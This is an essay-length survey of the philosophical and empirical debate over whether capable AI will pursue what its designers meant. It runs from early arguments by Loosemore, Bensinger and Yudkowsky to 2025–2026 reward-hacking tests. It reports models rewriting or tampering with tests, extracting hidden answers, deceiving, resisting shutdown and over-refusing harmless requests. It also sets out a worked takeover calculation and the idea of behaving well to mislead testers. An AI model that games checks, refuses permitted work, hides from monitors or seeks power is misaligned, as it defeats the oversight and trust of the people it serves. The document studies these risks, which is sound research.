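People who agree on all the facts sometimes go on arguing about a word, and they can have good reasons for doing so. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, imagine two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have tasted the same chili and agree about how it tastes. Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't. The word matters because once they both call the chili spicy, they will probably stop adding spice. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Each cook uses the word the way they think both of them should, and so argues for that usage without mentioning it.

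Another of their examples is a sports-radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. The speakers all knew how fast he was and which races he had won. But "athlete" is a word of praise, and they probably disagreed about whether a horse could deserve that praise.

"Intelligent" is also a word of praise, and Loosemore's refusal to apply it to the Nanny, his machine that puts everyone on a dopamine drip, may be partly a refusal to compliment it. But calling a machine intelligent can also be a warning. People who call the Nanny superintelligent are telling others to be careful of it, though they also seem to be admiring it. Calling it stupid avoids the praise but may make the machine sound harmless.

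The definition of "intelligent" could matter a good deal if a law used the word. Plunkett and Sundell compare two definitions of torture. The United Nations definition covers any act that inflicts severe suffering to get information or to punish. The US Justice Department once required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. Two people can agree about what waterboarding does to a prisoner and still seriously disagree about whether it is torture. Similarly, if a law required safety checks on every "highly intelligent" machine and a court used the word as Loosemore does, the Nanny would be exempt, which he presumably would not want. The drafters could avoid the problem by describing what the machine can do, such as making and carrying out plans that people can't stop.

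Plunkett and Sundell distinguish what a dispute is about from why people have it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to buy a car, but the argument is still about Subarus. Similarly, people may argue about the word "intelligent" because they disagree about how much to worry, but agreeing on the word would not settle how much to worry. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This seems right for disputes about machines too. Two people could agree to call the Nanny "efficient" and still disagree about whether anyone should risk building something like it.

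A heated disagreement also doesn't show that both sides are using a word in the same way. Plunkett and Sundell say in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* that inferring shared meaning from genuine disagreement takes substantial further argument. Loosemore and his critics plainly disagreed about something, but they could have meant different things by "intelligence".

### Five claims without the two words

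Applying Chalmers's test to the dispute about machines means removing "intelligence" and "goal", along with near-synonyms like "clever", "stupid", "want", "value" and "care". Instead of a machine's goal, we can discuss how it ranks plans, and instead of what people intended, the plan they would pick beforehand if they knew what each plan would lead to.

| Author | Original claim | Restatement | Would an opponent accept it? |
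|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | A machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy could tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. | A machine that can out-plan everyone can tell a drawing from a person, and will rank the person higher. | Yudkowsky accepts that it can tell them apart, but not that it will rank the person higher. |
| Loosemore | A machine that would drug everyone despite their protests could never have become superintelligent. | Too many of such a machine's earlier plans would have failed for it ever to overpower anyone. | Bensinger would not. |
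| Pinker | The ability to interpret a speaker's intentions is intelligence. | A machine that can overpower people can predict which plan a speaker would pick, and will carry out that plan. | Bostrom accepts the prediction, but not that the machine will act on it. |
| Bensinger | A superintelligence could understand human values and be indifferent to them. | A machine that can overpower people could predict which plan they would pick and carry out a different one. | Loosemore accepts this only for machines too weak to overpower anyone. |
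| Müller and Cannon | "a general intelligence would be able to reflect on goals and possibly revise them" | A machine that can think about anything people can think about could ask whether its ranking is justified, and might change it. | Häggström accepts this, but thinks that it would almost never change its ranking. |

Hibbard and Yudkowsky tried something similar in 2006, when they replaced the word "recognise" with one they both preferred. They still disagreed, so their dispute was not only about that word.

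Pinker's claim changes the most because it is about what counts as intelligence, and nothing is left of it without that word. The restatement is therefore based on how he used the claim, which was to rule out disasters like the flooded town. Ruling them out requires that the machine act on its prediction, and Bostrom denies that it necessarily will.

Loosemore and Bensinger still contradict each other when both words are removed. Bensinger thinks a machine could be both powerful and indifferent, and Loosemore thinks its indifference would have kept it from becoming powerful. But Chalmers has the people in the dispute restate their own views, and an outsider who does it for them may get them wrong. Loosemore might object that "earlier plans would have failed" leaves out the contradiction he saw at the centre of the machine's design.

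Müller and Cannon's claim changes little when restated without the two words, and their opponent accepts it because "possibly" makes it weak. To show that a superintelligence could not have just any goal, they need the stronger claim that a machine with an unjustified ranking would change that ranking. The restatement also still contains the word "justified", which may be as hard to replace as "right" was for the Kantian and the consequentialist.

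### Disagreements that disappear

System I correctly predicted that its designers would be horrified, and it drugged everyone anyway. To decide whether it was intelligent, we can distinguish two senses of the word. Intelligence(1) is skill at finding effective means, and intelligence(2) is that skill plus a disposition to take instructions as people meant them. System I has intelligence(1) but not intelligence(2). Bostrom and Loosemore could both agree to that without changing their minds about what the system would do next.

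The question of whether the drip plan is a mistake disappears in the same way. The plan is the best option by the machine's criterion, and the designers would never have picked it. The question of whether the racing boat that circled a harbour for points failed at its goal also disappears.

Some of the disagreement about what counts as superintelligence also disappears. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable planner could do catastrophic damage, but they don't call this a risk from superintelligence. Someone who expects the same damage and does call it that is using a different label. But Müller and Cannon also doubt that a mere planner could escape human control, and that question remains whichever label is used.

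Four disagreements are left, and people can state all of them without either word.

### Competence without the disposition

Bensinger thinks someone could build a machine that is able to out-plan all of humanity but not disposed to do what people meant, and Loosemore thinks nobody could. One example would prove Bensinger right, though such a machine could be disastrous for people. A failed attempt to build one would not prove Loosemore right, because another team might succeed with a different design.

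Weaker machines could still provide evidence. Suppose engineers took a system that was good at many things, including predicting people, and replaced its way of ranking plans with an arbitrary one. If the system still predicted and planned as well as before, that would support Bensinger, but if every such replacement ruined its planning, that would support Loosemore, who thinks that motivation and knowledge should come from the same web of constraints. Whichever side the result supported would then have to argue that it carries over to much more powerful machines.

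A general argument could also count as evidence. Railton and Heylighen both suggest that learning about the world and acquiring values may depend on each other. To support Loosemore, such an argument would have to show that a planner needs to be guided by other people's intentions, not merely to keep track of them. Con artists are evidence against him because they can read people's intentions very well without serving them, but they are evidence only about human levels of ability, and none of them has overpowered humanity.

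Even if Bensinger is clearly right, that would not show that anyone is likely to build such a machine. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by defending the claim that it is possible and then relying on the claim that it is likely.

### What developers' methods produce

Hibbard expected machines trained among people to rank things as people do. Yudkowsky thought the training examples would be consistent with too many other rankings. To find out who is right about a given training method, testers would have to measure a system's predictions and its choices separately, in situations where the choice that would score highest in training is not the one the designers want.

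Testers could first ask the system which plan its designers would pick and then let it choose a plan. If it predicts wrongly, its bad choice may be a misreading and is little evidence of its disposition. If it predicts correctly and chooses something else, it is indifferent. Testers would also need cases where the system has reason to think nobody is checking, because system I chose the good plan whenever its designers were likely enough to stop the bad one.

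Comparing systems of different strengths would also help. Suppose successive generations of systems built by one method predict their designers' wishes correctly 70, 90 and then 99 per cent of the time. If the share of good choices rises with that accuracy, even without supervision, that supports Hibbard. If it stays at 70 per cent, the systems are learning what people would pick but not becoming more disposed to choose it, which supports Yudkowsky.

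People could still disagree about what caused a good result. If the developers had trained the systems to follow intentions, the systems' success would show that this training works, but not that competence alone would have had the same effect. To find out whether it would, someone would have to train similar systems without that training.

More than one rule can fit the same training examples, as Yudkowsky's smileys showed, so a theoretical argument about which rule learning systems tend to settle on might also help. Hibbard's expectation would look much better if someone could explain why they tend to settle on the rule that people would use, whereas an explanation of why they tend to settle on some other rule would support Yudkowsky.

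### Judging ends and changing them

Müller and Cannon connect this disagreement with an old one between Immanuel Kant and David Hume. Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and better motivation to act on it, and Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon ask whether moral insight is possible without any motivation, whether a superintelligence could have no motivation, and whether it would be dangerous if it had none.

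The word "judge" can cause confusion here, because some philosophers say that anyone unmoved by a moral judgement never sincerely made it. We can again use Chalmers's labels and let judging(1) mean reaching moral conclusions that an expert would find hard to fault, and judging(2) mean reaching them and being moved by them. Judging(2) includes a motive by definition, so the dispute is over whether a machine that is very good at judging(1) will also end up judging(2).

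Imagine machines with many different rankings, each able to edit its own. Each concludes that its ranking is indefensible, and nobody rewards it for changing the ranking or threatens it if it doesn't. If most of them then changed their rankings in the direction their arguments supported, that would favour Kant. If they wrote the same arguments but left their rankings alone, that would favour Hume. Their training must not have taught them anything about acting on moral conclusions, since otherwise the result might only show what the developers had taught them.

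Decision theory alone can't settle the matter. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who points out that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utility function while keeping its probabilities fixed. The theory also doesn't specify when an agent should do this.

Perhaps nobody can judge ends at all. Müller and Cannon consider the view that calling one ranking of ends better than another always depends on some further ranking, so no ranking is better in itself. If this is true, a machine that reflects on its ends has nothing to discover. They reply that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption. Experiments could show whether machines change their rankings after reflection. But two people could watch the same experiment and still disagree about whether the new rankings were better, so this part of the dispute may be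 impossible to resolve.

### Whether a mismatch would show in time

Loosemore and Pinker expected people to notice a dangerous machine's defects before it could do much harm. Their opponents thought a machine could look fine until people could no longer correct it.

Some of this depends on how often the mismatch affects what a machine does. Suppose it affects one choice in 1,000, and testers check choices at random. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* checks is

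1 − 0.999^*n*,

which is about 39 per cent for 500 checks and 95 per cent for 3,000. But if the mismatch affects only choices the machine does not have yet, such as whether to drug a population, the chance is zero however many checks they make.

Researchers could gather evidence by having one team secretly train a system to rank plans by the wrong measure and another try to find the fault using ordinary tests. If the second team usually found the fault, and its repairs held after further training made the system more capable, that would support Loosemore and Pinker. If it often missed the fault, or if its repairs removed the bad behaviour only in the cases it had tested, that would support their opponents.

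The speed of progress matters too. If machines improve gradually, one with something to hide will probably start hiding it before it can do so well, and people may catch it. If abilities arrive suddenly, people may not get that chance. Clumsy attempts at deception by weak systems would therefore be worrying, but they would also suggest that people have a fairly good chance of correcting those systems. Finding no such attempts would be harder to interpret, because the systems might have nothing to hide or might hide it well. To tell which, testers would need a way to examine how a system ranks plans without relying on what it does or says.

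## 2022 to 2026: what counts as the goal of a language model

Hibbard, Loosemore and their critics argued about machines that nobody had built. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could type a request in English and see how a fairly capable machine interpreted it. The interpretation was usually close to what the person had meant.

Nobody wrote down a goal for a large language model to maximise. In the stories about smiley faces and dopamine drips, a programmer could point to the code that ranked outcomes. A language model is mostly a huge collection of numbers, called weights, which its developers adjust during training, and they can't point to the weights that hold its goal. People have to decide what such a model's objective is before they can ask whether the model would misread it.

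### How developers train a language model

Training usually has three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. The penalty for each prediction is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct word, and developers adjust the weights to lower the average penalty. For example, if the text is "He had stopped breathing, so she called an ambulance", a model that gave "ambulance" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.11, and one that gave it 0.1 gets about 2.30.

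To predict text like this well, a model has to learn a lot about what people do, want and disapprove of. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether the model helps anyone. A model with only this training may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists.

The second stage, instruction tuning, teaches the model to answer requests. Developers collect requests and good responses to them, then train the model to produce similar responses. Because the people who wrote the examples responded to what the requests meant, the model tends to learn to do the same.

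In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, and developers strengthen whatever led to the high-scoring ones. In conversation, the score often comes from a second model that has learned which responses people prefer, while in programming it may come from an automatic test. The scoring rule is a fixed specification, but it stays outside the model, and many different dispositions could earn the same scores. Yudkowsky made the same point about labelled pictures with his smiley example.

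### Where the goal might be

Suppose a user has a faulty program for converting dates and asks a model to make its tests pass. The model adds a few lines that check for the dates used in the tests and print the expected answers, but the program still gets all other dates wrong.

| What "its goal" might mean | In this example | Did the model achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| the wording of the prompt | the tests pass | yes |
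| what the user wanted | the program converts any date | no |
| the reward used in training | the tests pass | yes, if this were still training |
| the developer's written policy | do what the user meant, or admit failure | no |
| the learned goal | perhaps passing tests, perhaps seeming helpful | unclear from one case |

People who say that a model "maximises reward" are usually talking about the third row, but nobody gives the model reward in ordinary use. Rewards changed its weights during training, and its behaviour now depends on those weights and the prompt. It might have learned to seek reward, or to do something else that happened to earn reward during training.

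The prompt can change what a language model pursues from one conversation to the next. The same model may write an essay supporting a tax for one user and an essay opposing it for another, at their request. Its learned goal might be something more general, such as following instructions, or what it learned might be too messy to describe as a goal.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, should make MIRI's researchers somewhat more optimistic. He was not claiming they had thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and he asked readers not to read the post that way, but many did.

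Barnett wrote about what MIRI called the value identification problem, the problem of producing a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is, roughly as an ordinary person would judge it. A machine could understand human values without providing such a function, since it could lie about what it knows or stay silent. But GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers when people asked it ethical questions. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use the answers as an adequate value function.

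In the happiness-report example, the designers coded the goal as a count of reports because they had no way to write down what they wanted. With a model like GPT-4, they could describe each plan and ask for a score. The model would presumably score drugging everyone very low and improving living conditions high, and the designers could then train another system on those scores.

Barnett also pointed out that GPT-4 could describe what people meant and generally carried out their instructions as intended. But he did not claim that it cared about maximising human value, and he agreed that getting a machine to care was a further problem.

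### What MIRI had written

The dispute over Barnett's post was partly about what MIRI had claimed before language models existed, and its writings support both sides.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a man who wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building and gets a result he didn't want, because the wish left out nearly everything he valued about her. Yudkowsky granted that a finite description could cover every judgement the man would make, but wrote that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small." MIRI's Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, he used as an example the *Fantasia* scene where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI, and said the first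 difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

These passages are about stating a goal correctly. They support Barnett's claim that MIRI considered this difficult and important.

But MIRI had also written that understanding would not be enough. In the abstract of a 2016 paper, Soares warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". According to MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, developers must somehow build a system that both works out the intended goals and pursues them. MIRI added that writing out people's full intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", so a machine would have to learn them.

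Barnett is therefore right that MIRI described at least two difficulties but, as his critics point out, MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of what people want.

### The replies

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He distinguishes sharply between what a machine predicts and what it prefers. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because someone has to get all of it into the machine's preferences, and getting it into the predictions helps only a little. He compared that help to having very smooth ball bearings when trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

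One commenter summarized the disagreement as being about how much information developers need to supply. In this summary, Yudkowsky thinks human values are a small target, so a machine won't come to care about them by chance. Barnett's reply is that developers can now describe the target very briefly, by writing code that asks GPT what is good. Barnett accepted the summary as fair. A critic objected that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up what is good would be just as short, yet nobody thinks telephones have solved part of the problem.

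The telephone comparison is not quite fair, because developers can consult a model's judgement millions of times during training, which they can't do with a stranger's. A good source of scores is useful for reinforcement learning. The critic is right, though, that scores are useful only if training on them produces a system that pursues what they measure.

Soares had a different objection. Knowing that you should call an ambulance for a woman in labour when your car has a flat tyre is the easy part. The hard part is finding a measure that remains a good guide when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest on it. Suppose a model judges plans as people would, except that it gives a perfect score to one terrible plan in every 10,000. If a weak system considers 100 plans, the chance that it comes across one of these is only about 1 per cent:

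1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.01.

A system that searches 100,000 plans for the one a model scores highest is almost certain to find a bad plan that the model mistakenly gives a top score, and it will choose that plan or another with the same score. Maximising a model's score can therefore be dangerous even if the model answers ethical questions as well as people do. Soares said that people's own answers to ethical dilemmas would not be good enough for this purpose either. Barnett thought this standard was far higher than MIRI's earlier essays had implied.

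Bensinger doubted that MIRI had ever considered a usable value function an important part of the problem. Barnett answered by citing a page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, that he assumed Yudkowsky had written. The page describes a function that would take a physical description of the universe and give "our true intended notion of value *V* in all its glory". According to the page, combining this function with a superintelligence's knowledge of the world "probably solves the whole problem". The page is good evidence against Bensinger's historical claim, but the function it describes would be much better than GPT-4's opinion.

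Someone who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on the cauldron example said they chose it to illustrate a gap in theory, namely that nobody could write a simple formal description of a powerful planner that would fill a cauldron and stop. They had not meant to predict that a real machine would be unable to do it. Another commenter thought this missed the point, because MIRI had certainly claimed that nobody knew how to get a *general* AI to do small everyday tasks safely, and GPT-4 was roughly a general AI. Whether GPT-4 was general enough to count depends partly on what "general" means. The talk was about machines that plan well enough to see that someone might switch them off, and GPT-4 was not much of a planner.

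### Three tasks

Much of the confusion goes away if we separate three tasks: representing human values, stating them as a training target, and getting a system to pursue them. The table again uses the example of the designers who wanted a population's life to go well.

| Task | What success would look like | What MIRI expected | What language models changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| represent human values | a system predicts that the designers would hate the drug plan | a superintelligence would manage it | far weaker systems manage it in ordinary cases |
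| state them as a training target | the designers replace the count of reports with a measure that ranks the drug plan last | difficult | easier for ordinary plans, disputed for plans that a powerful search would find |
| get a system to pursue them | the system rejects the drug plan even when nobody can stop it | difficult | models usually follow the intention of ordinary requests, but people dispute what this shows |

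Barnett was writing mainly about the second task, but Yudkowsky's reply was about the third. A year later, Barnett said he had worded the post carelessly, and his restatement also involves the third task. He said that around 2015 many people expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would then follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually do what the user meant, so he thinks this worry was misguided as applied to them.

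The restatement is stronger because it is about what models do. MIRI's side could reply that system I also does what people mean in ordinary cases, whenever it expects the designers to stop it otherwise. But that explanation works only if the model plans around its supervisors. One of Barnett's defenders argued that if GPT-4 had secretly wanted to avoid being shut down, people would already have seen some incompetent attempts to take over.

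Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not share them. Prediction and action are hard to separate in a language model, because it acts by producing the text it has learned to produce. People can describe a helpful answer either as a prediction of what a helpful assistant would write or as helping. A third commenter was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He was more concerned with whether a powerful system would care robustly, meaning that it would care about nothing that conflicted with those preferences, would extend its care correctly to new situations and would keep caring under much stronger optimisation. He and Yudkowsky might disagree about the word "care" and still expect the same behaviour.

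Language models also affect an older argument about timing. Bensinger's 2013 essay relied on a machine acquiring its goal before it could understand people, which many others also expected. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well so early. Developers can now explain what they want to a system that already understands the words and isn't yet powerful enough to resist correction, but they still need training that makes it act on the explanation.

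### Writing interpretation into the aim

Developers have begun to write such explanations down. OpenAI has revised its document, the Model Spec, several times since 2024. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asks its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, using context and ordinary social norms to find the most plausible reading. If a request is unclear, the model may ask about it or make a sensible assumption, depending on how serious a mistake would be.

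In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic warns against reading requests too literally or too loosely. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word could be too literal an answer. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them.

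OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for interpretive reasonableness, and they have made it an explicit aim because they don't expect it to come automatically with intelligence. They differ more over reflective reasonableness. OpenAI does not want its models to adopt aims beyond those that follow from their instructions and the Model Spec. Anthropic hopes that Claude will have good values of its own and allows it to refuse a task it finds wrong, but asks it not to resist human oversight through deception or sabotage.

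A written policy states only the goal the developer intends. Both companies admit that their training is imperfect and that a model may not behave as its policy describes. A model could also learn to recite the policy without following it, and reading the policy more carefully would not fix that.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on the drives beneath the persona

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence with present methods will cause human extinction. They think training produces many strange drives that happened to earn high scores, and that these drives may have little to do with the polite assistant users meet. In their view, a superintelligence with such drives would most want a future that people would find worthless, and could bring it about.

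In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues. Training a language model to write flawed code also made it behave badly in unrelated ways, such as declaring itself a Nazi. This suggests that models have something like a general direction for good and bad behaviour, so developers who train a model to behave well in one area might improve its behaviour in others. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as a small positive sign, and think weak AI systems may be more useful than they had expected.

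They give two reasons why it would not make a superintelligence safe. The direction probably only resembles real goodness in familiar cases, and might, for example, put too much weight on social consensus. Models have also confused harmless requests with harmful ones, as when Meta's Llama 2 refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other reason is that a model can have a concept of goodness without that concept driving its behaviour. Light training can make the same model profess virtue or vice. They compare the model's personas to masks, and want to know what drives "the machinery that picks which mask to put forward". They point out that ChatGPT says people should not encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but has encouraged such delusions itself.

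This last example does not establish indifference, because a model that knows the general rule may misread the situation by failing to notice that the person it is talking to is psychotic. Someone would have to show that the model recognised the person's condition and encouraged the delusions anyway. But the distinction between a persona and whatever selects it seems sound, and a developer who has tested only the persona does not know how the model selects it.

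### Carlsmith on how much safety requires

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviews the book's argument. He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic and says he speaks only for himself. He finds it plausible that current methods give models strange motives, but doubts that this is enough to doom people.

Carlsmith is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that the motives will be so strange. Natural selection could not have made humans care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history no human had that concept. A language model acquires concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in its training, so they are available to shape its motives later. He also thinks that people who treat a model's bad behaviour in a new situation as evidence should do the same with its good behaviour. When he wrote, he had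 seen models deceive people and resist shutdown, but mostly for recognisable reasons such as finishing a task, not in pursuit of an alien long-term goal. He added that this could change fast.

Carlsmith's main argument would still apply if the motives were strange. He assumes Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a machine which optimises the whole future needs almost exactly the right values. But he argues that developers can instead aim for one that follows instructions safely, meaning it rejects any option to deceive people, escape their control or seize power. He thinks this leaves much more room for error.

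He compares two systems. One avoids lying because it has the human concept of honesty, and the other because it has a slightly different concept, "schmonesty". The two concepts agree throughout training but differ in some odd cases. If the first system is safe, the second may be too, as long as it never meets a case where schmonesty permits a dangerous lie. Two honest people probably also disagree about what counts as a lie in far-fetched cases, and we can still trust both.

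Carlsmith uses pictures of cats to explain the extra room for error. A program can recognise cats reliably in new photographs even if its concept of a cat is slightly wrong. If someone used the same program to search for the most catlike image possible, the result might not look like a cat at all. He thinks refusing to seize power is more like recognising a cat. In the earlier example of a model that misjudges one plan in 10,000, a system that checks a single proposed plan runs only a tiny risk of error, but one that searches for the highest-scoring plan is almost sure to find the mistake.

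This comparison works less well if the system is also trying hard to achieve something. If someone tells it to make as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law, it will look for profitable plans that pass its own check for lawfulness, and a plan that passes by mistake may be among the most profitable. Similarly, a machine that won't lie may find a way to take power without lying. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour.

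How serious the problem is depends on the machine's options. Carlsmith suggests weighing how much the machine wants power against how content it is without power, how much it dislikes the acts needed to gain it, and how much it fears failing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its best permitted option is worth 5 to it, a successful takeover 20 and a failed one −10, and that its aversion to the acts subtracts 8.

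| Chance that a takeover would succeed | Value of attempting it | Value of the best permitted option |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−10) − 8 = −12 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (−10) − 8 = 11.7 | 5 |

The machine has the same motives in both rows, but it attempts a takeover only in the second. Carlsmith accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of assuming that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, so that any desire for power would prompt one. That may be true of a superintelligence, but he is mainly concerned with systems of intermediate ability, which people can still restrict and which he hopes to use for research on making their successors safe.

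The two sides also disagree about how much the situations a machine faces would differ from its training. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike those in its training, "just by virtue of being more intelligent and having more options." Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to avoid this. They could increase a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it again at its new level. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work, so that it could not distinguish the checked cases from the rest.

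Carlsmith doesn't promise that developers will be that careful. His argument also offers no protection against a system that behaves well in order to mislead its testers, a possibility that worries him a great deal. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human machines with strange motives to refuse power, and he wants people to use the earlier systems to learn how to build AI that they can control more precisely.

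## 2025 and 2026: tests of systems that can state the intention and act against it

By 2025, language models could describe what a user wanted from a program and work for a long time on writing it, so researchers could compare a model's description with its work. They gave models tasks with flawed scoring and counted how often the models exploited the flaws.

A high rate of reward hacking doesn't by itself show that a model is indifferent. A model that rewrites a failing test may have misread the task, thinking that the test is wrong and the user wants it fixed. Or it may have no representation of the user's wishes at all, like the boat that circled the harbour. One way to tell misreading from indifference is to correct the model. A correction should change what it does if it misread the task, like system M, but not if it is indifferent, like system I.

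### Asking a model not to cheat

METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, tried this in a June 2025 report by adding different requests to a prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for MIRI, reproduces the results.

| Request added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| none | 80% |
| use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
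| don't cheat | 80% |
| don't reward hack | 70% |
| take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5 per cent, which is consistent with METR having tried each wording 20 times. With so few attempts, the difference between 80 and 95 per cent could easily be chance. But a model that hacked only because it thought any method was acceptable should have mostly stopped when METR asked it to use the intended methods, and it did not.

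This looks like indifference, though the model may not have classified its shortcut as cheating. That explanation is weak in some of METR's cases, where models such as OpenAI's o3 tampered with the function that the scoring program used to measure time. A model that can find that function can presumably infer that nobody who times a program wants a false reading.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act, and it sometimes shows what they thought they were doing. Rogero quotes OpenAI models that planned during training to make a check always come out true, and one that ended a similar plan with "Let's hack." But Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present an exploit as a legitimate solution. A model that sincerely believed such a rationale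 would be misreading the task.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

A model that passes a test may have solved the problem or exploited the test. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity by making honest success impossible. They took 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software from existing benchmarks, and changed the tests to contradict the written task. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected answer. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted another, so that no ordinary program could pass both.

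Zhong and colleagues then varied the instructions, but every version forbade changing the tests. The table gives the cheating rates on the short problems with conflicting tests.

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| follow the description and pass all tests | over 85% | over 85% |
| follow the description | over 85% | over 85% |
| follow the description, and if a test is flawed, stop and explain instead of working around it | 1% | 33% |

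The instruction in the first row requires two things that can't both be done, so a model that passes the tests may have made a reasonable guess about which one mattered more. GPT-5 nearly stopped cheating once the instruction ruled this out, as system M would, but o3 still cheated a third of the time.

Telling GPT-5 what people wanted made much less difference on the longer repairs. Even under the strict instruction, it cheated on 76 per cent of those with a one-off change and 54 per cent of those with conflicting tests. A looser instruction raised the rate for conflicting tests only to 66 per cent.

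However, the set-up put some pressure on the models. They had to continue for a fixed number of turns, and after each failed submission they received a report of the failed tests, which they might have taken as a sign that somebody wanted the tests to pass after all. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate on conflicting tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. So GPT-5 and o3 usually took an honest way out when they had a clear one, which a model whose goal was to pass the tests would have had no reason to do.

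One test required a single value to equal two different words. GPT-5 cheated by building an object that counts as equal to any word. A model is very unlikely to do this unless it has noticed that no ordinary value would pass. The instructions had told GPT-5 to stop and report that problem, so this cheating is better evidence of indifference than a wrong answer would be.

Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to replace some outdated option names in a piece of software, but a test required the old ones. The model kept preferring the old names and said this preserved compatibility with earlier versions. Another model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues say they can't tell whether Opus 4.1 invented a justification or misunderstood the task.

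Lack of ability doesn't explain the cheating well either. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones.

### Three time horizons for one model

Reward hacking also makes a model's capability hard to measure. METR measures capability with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted as cheating any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

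How testers count cheating can change the result. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly three times, failing three times and cheating four times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 per cent and the task is beyond the model's horizon. If testers discard the four cheating attempts, the rate is 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent, and the task is exactly at the horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the task is well within the horizon.

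METR got these results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| attempt discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven 40-hour weeks of work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. METR concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

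The three numbers reflect different ideas of success. Legg and Hutter's measure would count any reward the model collected, including reward it got by cheating. METR's usual rule is closer to Pinker's view that intelligence includes interpreting a speaker's intentions. But neither of these two numbers directly measures the model's instrumental competence. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. If cheating counts as success, the score may overstate how useful the model's skill is elsewhere, because customers' real problems don't come with hidden answers to find.

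METR's post was not entirely independent, because OpenAI had a legal right to review and approve it. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### What models say about their cheating

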